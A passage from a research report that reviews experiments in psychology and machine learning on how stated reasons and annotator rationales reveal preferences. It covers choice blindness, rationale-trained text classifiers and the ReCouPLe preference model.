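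In a second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. This time, the comparison group expected to explain the behaviour later, so both groups had reason to think it could be explained. Explaining made no difference when the patterns were perfect, but increased errors when they had exceptions. Explainers were still making more mistakes about the exceptions in the fifth and last round, after seeing the right answers several times. They also made slightly more mistakes about the other individuals, so over-generalization may not account for the whole effect.

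The robots with the "wrong" body shape were also exceptions, but a better rule covered them. The exceptions among the vehicles followed no rule, so explainers who kept looking for one wasted their time. The effect of asking for reasons may therefore depend on why a preference has exceptions. Someone who rejects referrals in emergencies is following a pattern, and explaining the rejections may help them state it. If someone simply likes a particular answer, having to explain it may lead them to invent a rule and apply it where they otherwise wouldn't.

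### What listeners infer from the factor a speaker cites

Most events have several causes, and people usually mention only one or two. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, studied what a listener can learn from which causes a speaker mentions. Suppose Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, and says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most listeners would guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

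In one version of the experiments, two billiard balls rolled towards a third, past barriers that let one ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In another, two employees entered an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Sometimes both events were necessary for the outcome, and sometimes either would have been enough. Participants watched both events happen, then chose which one better explained the outcome.

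In the first experiment, 154 people passed the comprehension checks. When both events were necessary, participants chose the unexpected one (the unlikely ball or the employee who should have stayed away) 89% of the time. When either event was enough, they chose it only 32% of the time. Participants then heard another person's explanation of a similar scene and rated whether the event that person cited was expected, from 0 (certainly expected) to 100 (certainly unexpected). Ratings averaged 85 when both events were necessary and 41 when either was enough.

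The second experiment, with 143 people, tested the reverse inference. Participants knew which event was unexpected and had to work out whether both had been necessary. Their own choices of explanation indicate what they should infer. They cited the unexpected event 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, hearing someone cite the unexpected event makes the probability that both were necessary

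(0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

Participants' average rating was 74 out of 100. Participants cited the expected event 13% of the time when both events were necessary and 67% of the time when either was enough, so hearing a speaker cite it should lower the probability that both were necessary to about 16%. The average rating in that case was 27, which is in the right direction but less extreme than the calculated value. Listeners seem to have a reasonable idea of how people choose what to mention, at least in a simple scene with two possible causes.

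These results are a problem for any learner that treats a speaker's silence about a condition as evidence that it was unnecessary. Under the reason model of precedent, for example, a judge who doesn't mention the leash has implied that the assistance dog would have won without it. But most participants in these experiments left out a necessary event because it was expected. They had to pick one explanation, and might have given both if allowed. An annotator typing a single clause is in much the same position. Most questions about medicines can wait until the pharmacy opens, so the annotator who preferred the ibuprofen answer had little reason to mention that this one could, even though the referral would be useless if it couldn't.

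### Learning a rule from violations

People can also infer a rule by seeing someone break it. Suppose a child gets into trouble for putting a toy on a shelf. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid seeing a toy there and leaving it. The narrower rule is *act-based*, because it prohibits people from causing an outcome but not from allowing it.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains people's preference for narrow rules by the size principle. If every known offender put a toy on the shelf, that would be odd under a rule that also covered children who merely left toys there. But *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the earlier study inferred an act-based rule after seeing a single violation. The size principle doesn't obviously explain such a strong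 effect, because if the broader rule covers twice as many equally likely kinds of violation, one example favours the narrower rule by only two to one.

Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn to expect act-based rules because most of the rules they know are act-based, though the bias might instead be innate. In the terms of the previous section, the participants had a strong prior, and one example was enough to confirm it.

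Researchers can use the same approach to study whom a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that people can learn through ordinary statistical reasoning that a rule binds only one group, without a deep-rooted tribal bias. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols also offers an account of how people come to believe that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted. Someone who believes this will assume that a prohibition doesn't cover cases it doesn't mention.

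These studies concern prohibitions, which differ from stated reasons for preferences, and no participant had to explain why they liked something. The useful lesson for a learner is that people approach a new rule with expectations about its scope, formed from other rules they have met. A developer could give a model similar expectations by training it on many reasons whose scope is already known, instead of having it start with equal probabilities for every scope on a list.

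### Whether the stated reason was the cause

So far, this report has treated a speaker's reason as a guide to other cases because it presumably led to the first judgment. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

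Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgments with a plausible theory about what usually causes such judgments, not by observing their own thinking. They described a study in which students rated a job applicant after reading a file about her. The researchers varied several details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students were poor judges of which details had influenced their ratings, except for their ratings of her intelligence. Their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard what kinds of detail the file contained.

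Critics disputed how much these studies tested. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the effects came from comparing groups who had seen different information, so a student who saw only one version of the file could not compare it with the others. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, considered people's reports of what they are thinking during a task much more reliable than their answers when asked afterwards why they did something. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerned such answers.

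The stockings result is also ambiguous. Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that position may have influenced the choice through something the shoppers could report. If people examined the stockings from left to right and the last pair seemed slightly better made, "it's better made" would correctly explain their choice even though it was wrong about the stockings.

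More recent work finds that people understand some of their choices quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options with several attributes, fitted computational models to those choices, and compared the models with the participants' own accounts of how they had decided. The accounts were often accurate. The options in these tasks differed on attributes that people could see and name, whereas the options in the stockings study were identical, which hid the real influence. Comparing two AI answers usually falls somewhere between these cases, because an annotator can see that one answer is longer but may not realize that length affects their judgment.

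### Defending choices they had not made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to guarantee that a stated reason was not the cause of a choice. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 people chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. One man explained that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

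The researchers compared these explanations with those people gave for their real choices, and found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. A learner therefore can't expect to identify invented reasons by their wording. The effect, called *choice blindness*, also occurs with things other than faces. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), the researchers secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69% of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversal. Many went on to argue for the opposite of what they had first said. Wu's experiment, described earlier, extended the finding to comparisons of AI answers.

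The detection rates depend on how researchers ask. Some participants may notice a swap and say nothing, out of politeness or because they assume they made a mistake. Others may have forgotten which face they chose. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants describe in detail how they had decided. For those choices, participants detected 80% of the swaps. This suggests that people can give a better account of a choice with careful help, though the interview may also have fixed the chosen face in their memory. Most developers couldn't run such interviews for every comparison, but they could run them for a sample to find out how reliable the reasons people give without an interview are.

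### Reasons that change the preference

Asking people for reasons before they choose can change what they choose. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them, while the other group just rated them. The ratings from the group that just rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.11 for the group that gave reasons.

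Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be what matters most to them, and then adjust their preferences to fit. Someone might mention that a jam is lumpy and talk themselves into disliking it. The study measured how closely students agreed with experts, which isn't the same as how well they knew what they liked, and its sample of 49 students was small.

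A later experiment did not need experts. In *Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the other students, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. So at least some of the reasons they thought of did not reflect what they later valued.

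Asking annotators to give reasons for their comparisons may therefore change the preferences a developer records. Recording each choice before asking for the reason protects the first choice in a session, but not later ones. The simplest check is to have some annotators give no reasons and see whether their choices differ.

### A cause and a standard

A stated reason can be evidence of the judgment's *cause*, meaning that the person would have been less likely to prefer the second ibuprofen answer without the referral. It can also be evidence of an *endorsed standard*, which the person accepts on reflection and is prepared to apply to other cases. Someone who cites the referral but was swayed by the answer's length can be wrong about the cause and still sincere about the standard, and may later mark down a long answer that doesn't mention a pharmacist.

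To test whether a stated feature caused a choice, we have to vary the feature and see what people choose. Nisbett and Wilson did this with the job applicant's file, and Morris and colleagues drew similar conclusions from patterns across many choices. To test the pharmacist reason, a developer could show the same annotator, or similar annotators, a long answer without a referral and a short answer with one. This test is unnecessary for the swapped trials in choice blindness experiments, because the person never made the choice that the reason is meant to explain.

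To test the standard, we have to return to the person later with new cases. Choice blindness researchers have done something close to this. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson and colleagues, 2014), people who saw the same pairs of faces again were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had handed it to them as their choice. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of people's answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their attitudes shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for those answers. The experiment had 140 participants, and the researchers got the same results with another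 232.

The arguments in that study can't have caused the original answers, but people who gave them were more likely to hold the new view afterwards. An invented reason can therefore predict later judgments quite well. In the poster experiment, however, the reasons students came up with led them to choices they later liked less. That experiment measured whether people stayed happy with a choice, while the first study measured whether they kept a view. People can keep a political opinion without ever discovering that it doesn't suit them, but a student who sees a poster every day may soon notice that they don't like it.

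Strandberg and colleagues' result also shows why persistence is not enough to make a standard the person's own. Their participants might well have rejected the new attitude if they had learned that it began with a trick. Agreeing with a description of one's preferences is not enough either, since people sometimes endorse summaries that don't predict their choices any better. A stricter test would tell the person what seems to have influenced them and then ask whether they still accept the reason. The annotator might see evidence that they usually prefer longer answers, and then compare two equally long answers about warfarin, only one of which includes a referral. If they choose the answer with the referral and say they would want a referral for other drug interactions too, the learner has good evidence of a standard, even if length decided the original comparison.

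## Experiments on text classifiers trained with human rationales

Suppose an annotator reads a film review: "Out in March. The plot is predictable and I checked my watch twice." The annotator labels it negative and highlights "predictable". The highlight is a *rationale*, a stated reason recorded as training data, either as highlighted words or as free text. A text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, must learn from the label and the highlight how to classify other reviews.

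The highlight can mean at least three things. Perhaps the annotator meant only that "predictable" counted against this film, and had no view about a thriller that is "never predictable". Perhaps the word signals a negative review wherever it appears. Or perhaps the classifier should ignore every word the annotator left unmarked. That would rightly exclude "March", but it would also exclude the remark about the watch.

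*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) points out that a program can use explanations to constrain a model only if someone specifies what the explanations imply about the model. Every training method builds in such an interpretation, which researchers usually choose without consulting the annotator. The experiments in this section date from 2007 to 2023 and used much smaller models than today's, but they tested these interpretations more directly than most later work.

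### Deleting the highlighted words

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) reports experiments on 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One person highlighted phrases in 1,800 of the reviews, typically between eight and nine per review. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and labels a review positive if the weights of its words add up to more than zero.

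For each highlighted phrase, the program made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. It then required the classifier to be less sure of the label for the copy than for the original:

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

Here x is the review, v is the copy, w is the list of word weights, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin μ sets how much less confident the classifier must be about the copy than about the review. The classifier can violate this requirement but is penalized for doing so, since annotators sometimes highlight the wrong thing.

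Although the word is deleted from only one review, the highlight becomes evidence about the word in general, because this classifier uses a single weight for "predictable" in every review. Suppose a review contains 100 different words, each of which counts for 0.1 after the program adjusts for length, and suppose μ is 0.2. If "predictable" appears once in a negative review, the classifier can meet the requirement only by giving it a weight of −2 or lower. That weight then counts against a film that is "never predictable", although other reviews may raise the weight again and "never" may acquire a positive weight.

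The highlights improved accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from the same collection:

| Reviews used in training | No highlights | Highlights on half | Highlights on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators and found that highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of them and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. For the first three, 800 reviews with highlights would take about as long as 1,600 without, and the classifier trained on the 800 highlighted reviews was slightly more accurate.

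The results counted against the idea that unmarked words don't matter. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. This is unsurprising, because the instructions told annotators that they needn't mark everything. The least thorough annotator marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough more than 11. The most thorough annotator marked 80% of the phrases the least thorough one chose, but the least thorough marked only 40% of the phrases the most thorough one chose.

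Annotators also disagreed about which label a phrase supported. One highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" to support a positive label, and another highlighted part of the same passage to support a negative one. A classifier that learned a weight for "flaws" from the second annotator would learn from a misreading.

In *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), the learner instead models how annotators choose what to highlight. It estimates how probable an annotator's marks would be if the annotator had a given set of word weights in mind, and uses that probability as evidence about the weights. This resembles estimating a speaker's habits of explanation. The 2007 paper had already noted that such a model would need to allow for annotators' limited patience, sloppiness and bias towards certain kinds of feature.

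### Penalizing features marked irrelevant

Annotators can also mark what a classifier should *not* use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained neural networks with a penalty on *input gradients*. An input gradient measures how much the network's output would change if one feature of the input changed slightly. For a single training example, the quantity to minimize is

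−Σ_k y_k log p_k + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂(Σ_k log p_k)/∂x_d)²

The network gives category k the probability p_k, and y_k is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. A_d is 1 if the annotator marked feature d irrelevant in this example, and 0 otherwise. The first part penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes sensitivity to features marked irrelevant. The full loss sums both parts over all examples and adds a standard penalty on large parameters.

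To apply this method to the film review, a developer could set A_d to 1 for every word except "predictable", which would discourage the network from using the other words. The penalty is soft, so the network could still use the remark about the watch if that improved its fit to the labels enough to outweigh the penalty.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images and tables. In one experiment, the network had to recognize handwritten digits in images that each had a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

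In another test, they added measurements of flowers to data about breast tumours. Without the penalty, accuracy averaged 92% when the test cases included the flower measurements and 81% when they didn't. With the penalty, removing the flower measurements made almost no difference.

These are large out-of-distribution gains, but the reasons were unusually easy to generalize. A grey square is irrelevant to every digit, so the network couldn't extend that annotation too far. Release months are probably irrelevant to nearly all film reviews, which is true of very few other words.

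A third test measured how many annotations the network needed. It used tiny images that the network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. To make it learn the top-row rule instead, Ross and colleagues had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. If they included annotated images in every batch of training examples, 50 were enough. Although each annotation applied to only one image, the annotations changed how the network classified images that had none.

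The same test showed that a correct rationale can reduce accuracy at first. With annotations marking everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. But annotations marking the corners as irrelevant reduced accuracy until the network had enough images to learn the other rule, which may be harder.

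The number λ₁ controls how much weight the rationales get relative to the labels. Developers usually choose such numbers by checking accuracy on held-out examples. This can fail if those examples contain the same spurious feature as the training data, because a network that relies on it will score well. Ross and colleagues suggest making the two parts of the loss roughly equal in size. If λ₁ is far too large, the network does no better than guessing.

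### Rules that fire too widely

A written explanation can express conditions that a highlight can't, such as how far apart two words are or that a word is missing. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, asked annotators to explain each label in a sentence. In one task, the annotators decided whether a news sentence implied that two named people were married. A typical explanation was that "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. The system used these explanations as follows:

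1. A parser turns each explanation into several possible *labelling functions*, short programs that label a sentence true or false, or abstain.
2. Filters discard functions that mislabel the example they came from, give every sentence the same label, or duplicate another function. If one explanation still has several functions left, the system keeps the one that applies to the fewest sentences.
3. The remaining functions run on thousands of unlabelled sentences. The system estimates how reliable each one is from how often it agrees with the others, and combines their votes.
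4. An ordinary classifier trains on the combined labels.

Hancock and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 100. Across the marriage task and two biomedical tasks, 30 explanations gave an average F1 of 46.6. Annotators could label 60 sentences in the same time, and those labels gave an average of 30.2. On the marriage task, 30 explanations did better than 3,000 labels (50.1 against 41.8) but worse than 10,000 (55.0). On a task about proteins, 300 labels were enough to do better than the explanations.

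Much of this advantage comes from applying each explanation to thousands of sentences, but this also spreads mistakes. One annotator wrote that a pair was married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. The correctly parsed rule was right only 13.6% of the time. It would wrongly label Gordon and David as married in "Her husband Gordon met David Hill". An incorrectly parsed version, which required "husband" to come before the second name, was right 66.2% of the time, probably because the first person named is then often the wife.

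The parser wasn't the main problem. When Hancock and colleagues replaced its output with perfect translations made by hand, the average F1 rose only from 46.6 to 46.8. Without the filters, it fell to 31.2. They could make a perfectly translated rule more accurate 57% of the time by changing a single element, though they chose these changes using the test set, so that figure is somewhat inflated. But the "husband" rule clearly failed because the explanation left out a condition any reader would have supplied, that the other named person has to be the wife.

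### Learning where a rule should not fire

If an explanation leaves out the conditions under which it applies, a learner can try to find them from data. In *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020), Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues had people label an example and then generalize it into a rule. Someone who labels "I highly recommend this modest priced cellular phone" as positive might write the rule that any review containing "highly recommend" is positive. That rule wrongly labels a review by a customer who would highly recommend the phone if the service weren't so poor.

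Awasthi and colleagues assume that each rule is reliable near the example that prompted it and becomes unreliable further away. Their system jointly trains one network to predict a text's label and another to predict whether a given rule really applies to that text. The second network learns that a rule applies to its own example but not to any labelled text where the rule gives the wrong answer.

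Most texts have no label, so the system also penalizes disagreement between the networks. If q is the probability that the rule applies, and p is the probability of the label the rule gives, the penalty is

−log(1 − q(1 − p))

Suppose q is 0.9, but the classifier gives the rule's label a probability of only 0.1. The penalty is −log(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.66. Training can reduce it by raising the classifier's probability for that label, or by lowering q, which treats the rule as less likely to apply here. If q falls to 0.1, the penalty drops to about 0.09 and the rule has almost no influence on the label.

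The clearest results came from sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. People took 90 minutes to label 68 questions and turn each one into a rule. After seeing "How do you throw a housewarming party?", for example, someone wrote a rule that questions starting with phrases like "how do" or "what does" ask for a description. That rule would also cover "What does NASA stand for?", which asks for the meaning of an abbreviation instead.

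The rules people gave as reasons for their labels applied to 4,637 unlabelled questions but were right only 64% of the time. A classifier trained on the 68 labels alone scored 72.9%. Adding the rules' majority votes as extra training labels lowered this score by 1.4 points, while learning limits on where the rules apply raised it by 11.7 points. Within those limits, the rules were right 98% of the time.

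Gains on four other datasets were smaller, between 0.8 and 4.2 points, and on one of them a rival method did better. The 98% figure leaves out any cases where the system suppressed a rule that would have applied correctly, so it doesn't measure under-generalization. All the tests used cases from the same source as the training data, so they don't show whether the learned limits would hold elsewhere.

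Pairing each rule with its example had little effect on performance. When Awasthi and colleagues removed the requirement that a rule apply to its own example, accuracy on the questions fell only from 84.5% to 83.8%, and performance on a spam dataset rose slightly. The limits on a rule's scope must have come mostly from other labelled cases and from conflicts between rules. This suggests that a few contrasting questions would reveal more about the scope of the pharmacist reason than a closer study of the original comparison would.

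Examples can still help people check a rule. *Rule By Example* (2023) applied a similar pairing to hate speech, and one of the rule sets it used was derived from human rationales. Its system shows the rules and examples behind a prediction, so whoever wrote the rules can see what went wrong and change them.

In 2021, Yao and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, under-generalization. They too turned explanations into rules, but matched them loosely to new sentences, so that a rule written for one wording could also cover a paraphrase. A rule about "predictable" might then apply to "you can see the ending coming". Loose matching makes it even more necessary to limit the rules.

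### Rationales that leave out what matters

A learner can choose a sensible scope and still fail because the rationale is poor. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, examined three reading tasks in which a model judges a claim or an answer against a text. They first asked whether human highlights contain enough information. On one task, which used questions about short passages, a model trained on full passages scored 68%, but 74% when it could see only the sentences people had highlighted.

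This average includes many failures. When the model saw only the highlighted sentences, it answered wrongly in 26% of cases, but it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full passage. Hiding the unmarked text therefore corrected about 13 answers in every 100 and made about 7 others wrong.

Some highlights leave out a fact the reader needs. In one fact-checking example, the text states that Legendary Entertainment made a deal with Warner Bros. and later became a subsidiary of the Wanda Group. The claim to check was that Legendary is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's highlight omitted the sentence about Wanda, and without it the claim is much harder to reject. A model that selected that sentence itself still accepted the claim, so a better rationale might not have been enough.

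Carton and colleagues also deliberately damaged the highlights. In the passage task, removing about 40% of the highlighted words was enough to eliminate the highlights' advantage over the full text. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. Highlighting too little is therefore a bigger problem than highlighting too much, at least for a method that hides the unhighlighted text.

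The standard method does hide everything else. It trains one network to imitate the human highlights and another to answer using only the words that the first selects. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary model, and with the best modified version that Carton and colleagues found:

| Task | Ordinary model | Standard use of highlights | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
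| Fact-checking | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The best versions penalized the model more for missing a highlighted word than for selecting an extra one, selected whole sentences, or tagged words as important without hiding the others. Each change weakens the assumption that unmarked words are worthless. The improvement on the last task was not statistically significant. For the first two tasks, the best version was selected from 72 trained models, so those gains may be somewhat overstated.

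Discarding poor rationales was less successful. Carton and colleagues had a model learn only from highlights that allowed it to answer correctly, and this made no difference or reduced accuracy. The model had fewer highlights to learn from and became worse at reproducing even the good ones.

### Explanations that fit only one case

An explanation can be correct and complete and still teach nothing about other cases. Hase and Bansal give an invented example in which someone asks how long it takes to travel from Addis Ababa to Dessie. The explanation is that the cities are 400 km apart by road and a car averages 50 km/h, so the trip takes about eight hours. The distance is useless for any other journey, but the method and the assumption that the traveller is going by car would carry over.

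Their own system stores explanations from training. Given a new text, it retrieves explanations that seem relevant and processes them together with the text. An explanation's scope is thus the set of cases for which the system retrieves it. On an artificial task designed to make explanations useful, this approach scored above 95%, while models without explanations scored below 65%. On three existing datasets with human explanations, it did not improve performance.

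Hase and Bansal list six conditions that retrieval needs and conclude only that at least one of them fails for these datasets, so the experiment doesn't establish that the human explanations were too specific. The explanations may also have repeated information the models already had. A large language model stores a great deal of knowledge and can often infer a task from the input, so for some tasks a person may have nothing to add.

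They also warn that experiments can overestimate the value of explanations, because people's explanations often reveal the label, as in "this is negative because the critic was bored". If a system receives a new human explanation with every test case, part of its apparent improvement may come from a person labelling the case for it.

### Tests on other kinds of text

Both of these studies measured accuracy mainly on cases like those in training, where a model can do well by relying on spurious features. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, trained a language model on short film reviews and then tested it on longer film reviews and on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. During training, they penalized differences between the words the model relied on and the words people had highlighted:

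total loss = classification loss + λ × difference from the human highlights

They also tried replacing the highlights with general lists of emotional words, which treat a word such as "predictable" as important wherever it appears. They tested several ways to measure what the model relied on and how far this was from the human marks. The table gives the accuracy for one of the better combinations:

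| Training | Short film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Labels and highlights | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Labels and word lists | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 94.3% |

The rationales made no real difference on short film reviews, the kind used in training, but helped on the other reviews. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, highlights raised the F1 score on an unfamiliar dataset from 46% to as much as 55%, but didn't significantly improve it on the familiar one. Testing only familiar cases can therefore miss much of the benefit of rationales.

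But the benefit depended heavily on the method. With the worst combination, accuracy on long film reviews fell to 75%. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the runs without rationales varied widely on the long reviews, so the exact size of the gain on those reviews is uncertain.

The word lists did almost as well as the highlights, and sometimes better. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the lists contain general knowledge about emotional language, while highlights partly reflect the particular reviews they came from. If so, models could learn too little from the highlights that applies beyond those reviews, though nobody tested that explanation directly.

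The word lists rarely helped on artificial sentences written to test specific abilities, such as handling negation or ignoring a change of name. Only one of the six combinations trained with lists made fewer errors on average than the model trained on labels alone, while several of those trained with highlights did. A list that records "predictable" as usually a complaint can't record that "never predictable" is praise.

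Joshi and colleagues also compared highlighting with adding labels. Starting from 1,000 labelled reviews, half an hour of highlighting, enough for about 16 reviews, improved accuracy on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling new ones. This probably exaggerates the advantage of highlighting, since small batches of new labels made the model slightly worse, perhaps because the new annotators judged reviews differently than the original annotators did. With 48 hours, new labels brought larger gains than highlighting.

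### Telling the errors apart

When a classifier misuses a rationale, the remedy depends on the error. If a rule is right about its own example but wrong about many others, like the "husband" rule, it needs a limit on where it applies, and a modest number of labelled cases may be enough to find one. This error is the best documented, because Awasthi and colleagues gained 11.7 points by changing only where the rules applied. If a rule is right whenever it applies but rarely does, the learner needs a more general description or looser matching. The evidence that rules applying too rarely made rationales less useful is weaker, since the null results on real datasets have other possible explanations.

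A developer can check for a poor rationale by showing a second person only the highlighted words and asking for the label. If that person can't give it, as might happen with the rationale that is missing the sentence about the Wanda Group, changing the rule's scope won't help. Either the annotator needs to mark more text or the learner needs to keep using the unmarked text.

Current language models learn from film criticism that "predictable" is usually a complaint, so a highlight that conveys only this probably adds little. But if a particular viewer likes predictable films, a label with a reason attached may be the model's only evidence of it.

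## Experiments on learning a user's preferences from stated reasons

A taste for predictable films goes against what language models have learned about film criticism, and most people have a few unusual tastes like that. An assistant can learn these tastes only from the person's own choices and remarks, and it usually has few of either. It therefore has to infer more from each stated reason, and if it misjudges how broadly a reason applies, it will keep making the same mistake with that person.

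### Separating the reason from everything else

Hwang and colleagues, who ran the two-cube test described earlier, designed a method called ReCouPLe that builds the stated reason into a preference model's score. A neural network turns each option, such as a recording of a robot's movements, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, φ. A language model with fixed parameters turns the task description into a second embedding, θ, and the stated reason into a third, ψ. The option's score is the inner product φ·θ, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

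ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder at right angles to it. This also divides the score in two:

r = r∥ + r⊥, where r∥ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖²

The reason accounts for r∥, and r⊥ covers everything else about the option. Suppose a person prefers option A to option B. Let Δ∥ be A's lead over B in the reason-aligned part of the score, and Δ⊥ its lead in the remainder. Training minimizes a *reason loss*,

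−log σ(Δ∥)

which is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the reason-aligned part alone. The model therefore has to explain the choice by the stated reason. One version of ReCouPLe assumes that the remainder made no difference to the preference, and adds an *equality loss*:

(Δ⊥)²

The other version assumes only that the remainder mattered less than the reason, and adds an *inequality loss*:

−log σ(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) − log σ(Δ∥ + Δ⊥)

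The first term is small when the reason-aligned lead exceeds the other lead, and the second term is the Bradley–Terry loss on the whole score. Both versions also penalize the model if the reason-aligned part makes up more than a chosen share of the total, because the remainder could otherwise shrink to nothing.

Suppose the longer ibuprofen answer scores 2 points higher for the referral and 1 point higher for everything else. The reason loss is 0.13 in both versions. The equality loss is 1, so training strongly pushes the model to stop giving credit for length and bullet points. The inequality loss is only 0.36, so the model can still give them some credit. The equality version suits someone who would have been indifferent between the answers without the referral, and the inequality version suits someone who also liked the bullet points a little.

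The formula for r∥ also determines the reason's scope. The product ψ·θ measures how closely the language model associates the reason with the task, and training never changes this product. If the model associates "ask a pharmacist" with medical questions but not with tenancy agreements, the referral will count for medical questions and hardly at all for tenancy agreements. This scope is a reasonable first guess, but it comes from general associations between texts, not from the person. It may also be wrong for the user who is vomiting blood, because their question looks much like other questions about ibuprofen.

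### What the robot tests found

The table gives the share of test pairs in which each model scored the preferred option higher. All three models were trained on several tasks at once, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test | No reasons | Equality version | Inequality version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube, colours swapped | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Place the larger cube, colours swapped | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
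| Pick and place an object, a task absent from training | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Push an object, background colours swapped | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Push an object past a wall, background colours swapped | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

In the first two tests, the larger cube was always red in one training task and always blue in the other. Size explained every choice, and the paired recordings differed little in other ways, so the equality version's strict assumption was nearly true. In the background tests, the reasons varied from pair to pair and the recordings differed in general quality, so the strict assumption was false, and the inequality version did better. The reasons also varied on the unseen task, but the equality version was slightly ahead, so these results don't give a firm rule for choosing between the two. Reasons didn't always help. When Hwang and colleagues trained on four cube tasks,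 the equality version scored 0.86 on pulling the larger cube, while the model without reasons scored 0.91.

Much of the benefit came from what the reason excluded. When Hwang and colleagues removed the loss on the remainder, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 0.87 to 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the model without reasons. They also tested a simpler method that rewarded the model for scoring the preferred option higher along the reason's direction but ignored the remainder. It too did little better than using no reasons (0.62 on picking up the cube). They adapted this method from Pragmatic Feature Preferences, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the original, each option comes with a list of features drawn up in advance, and people say which features are relevant and which option does better on each.

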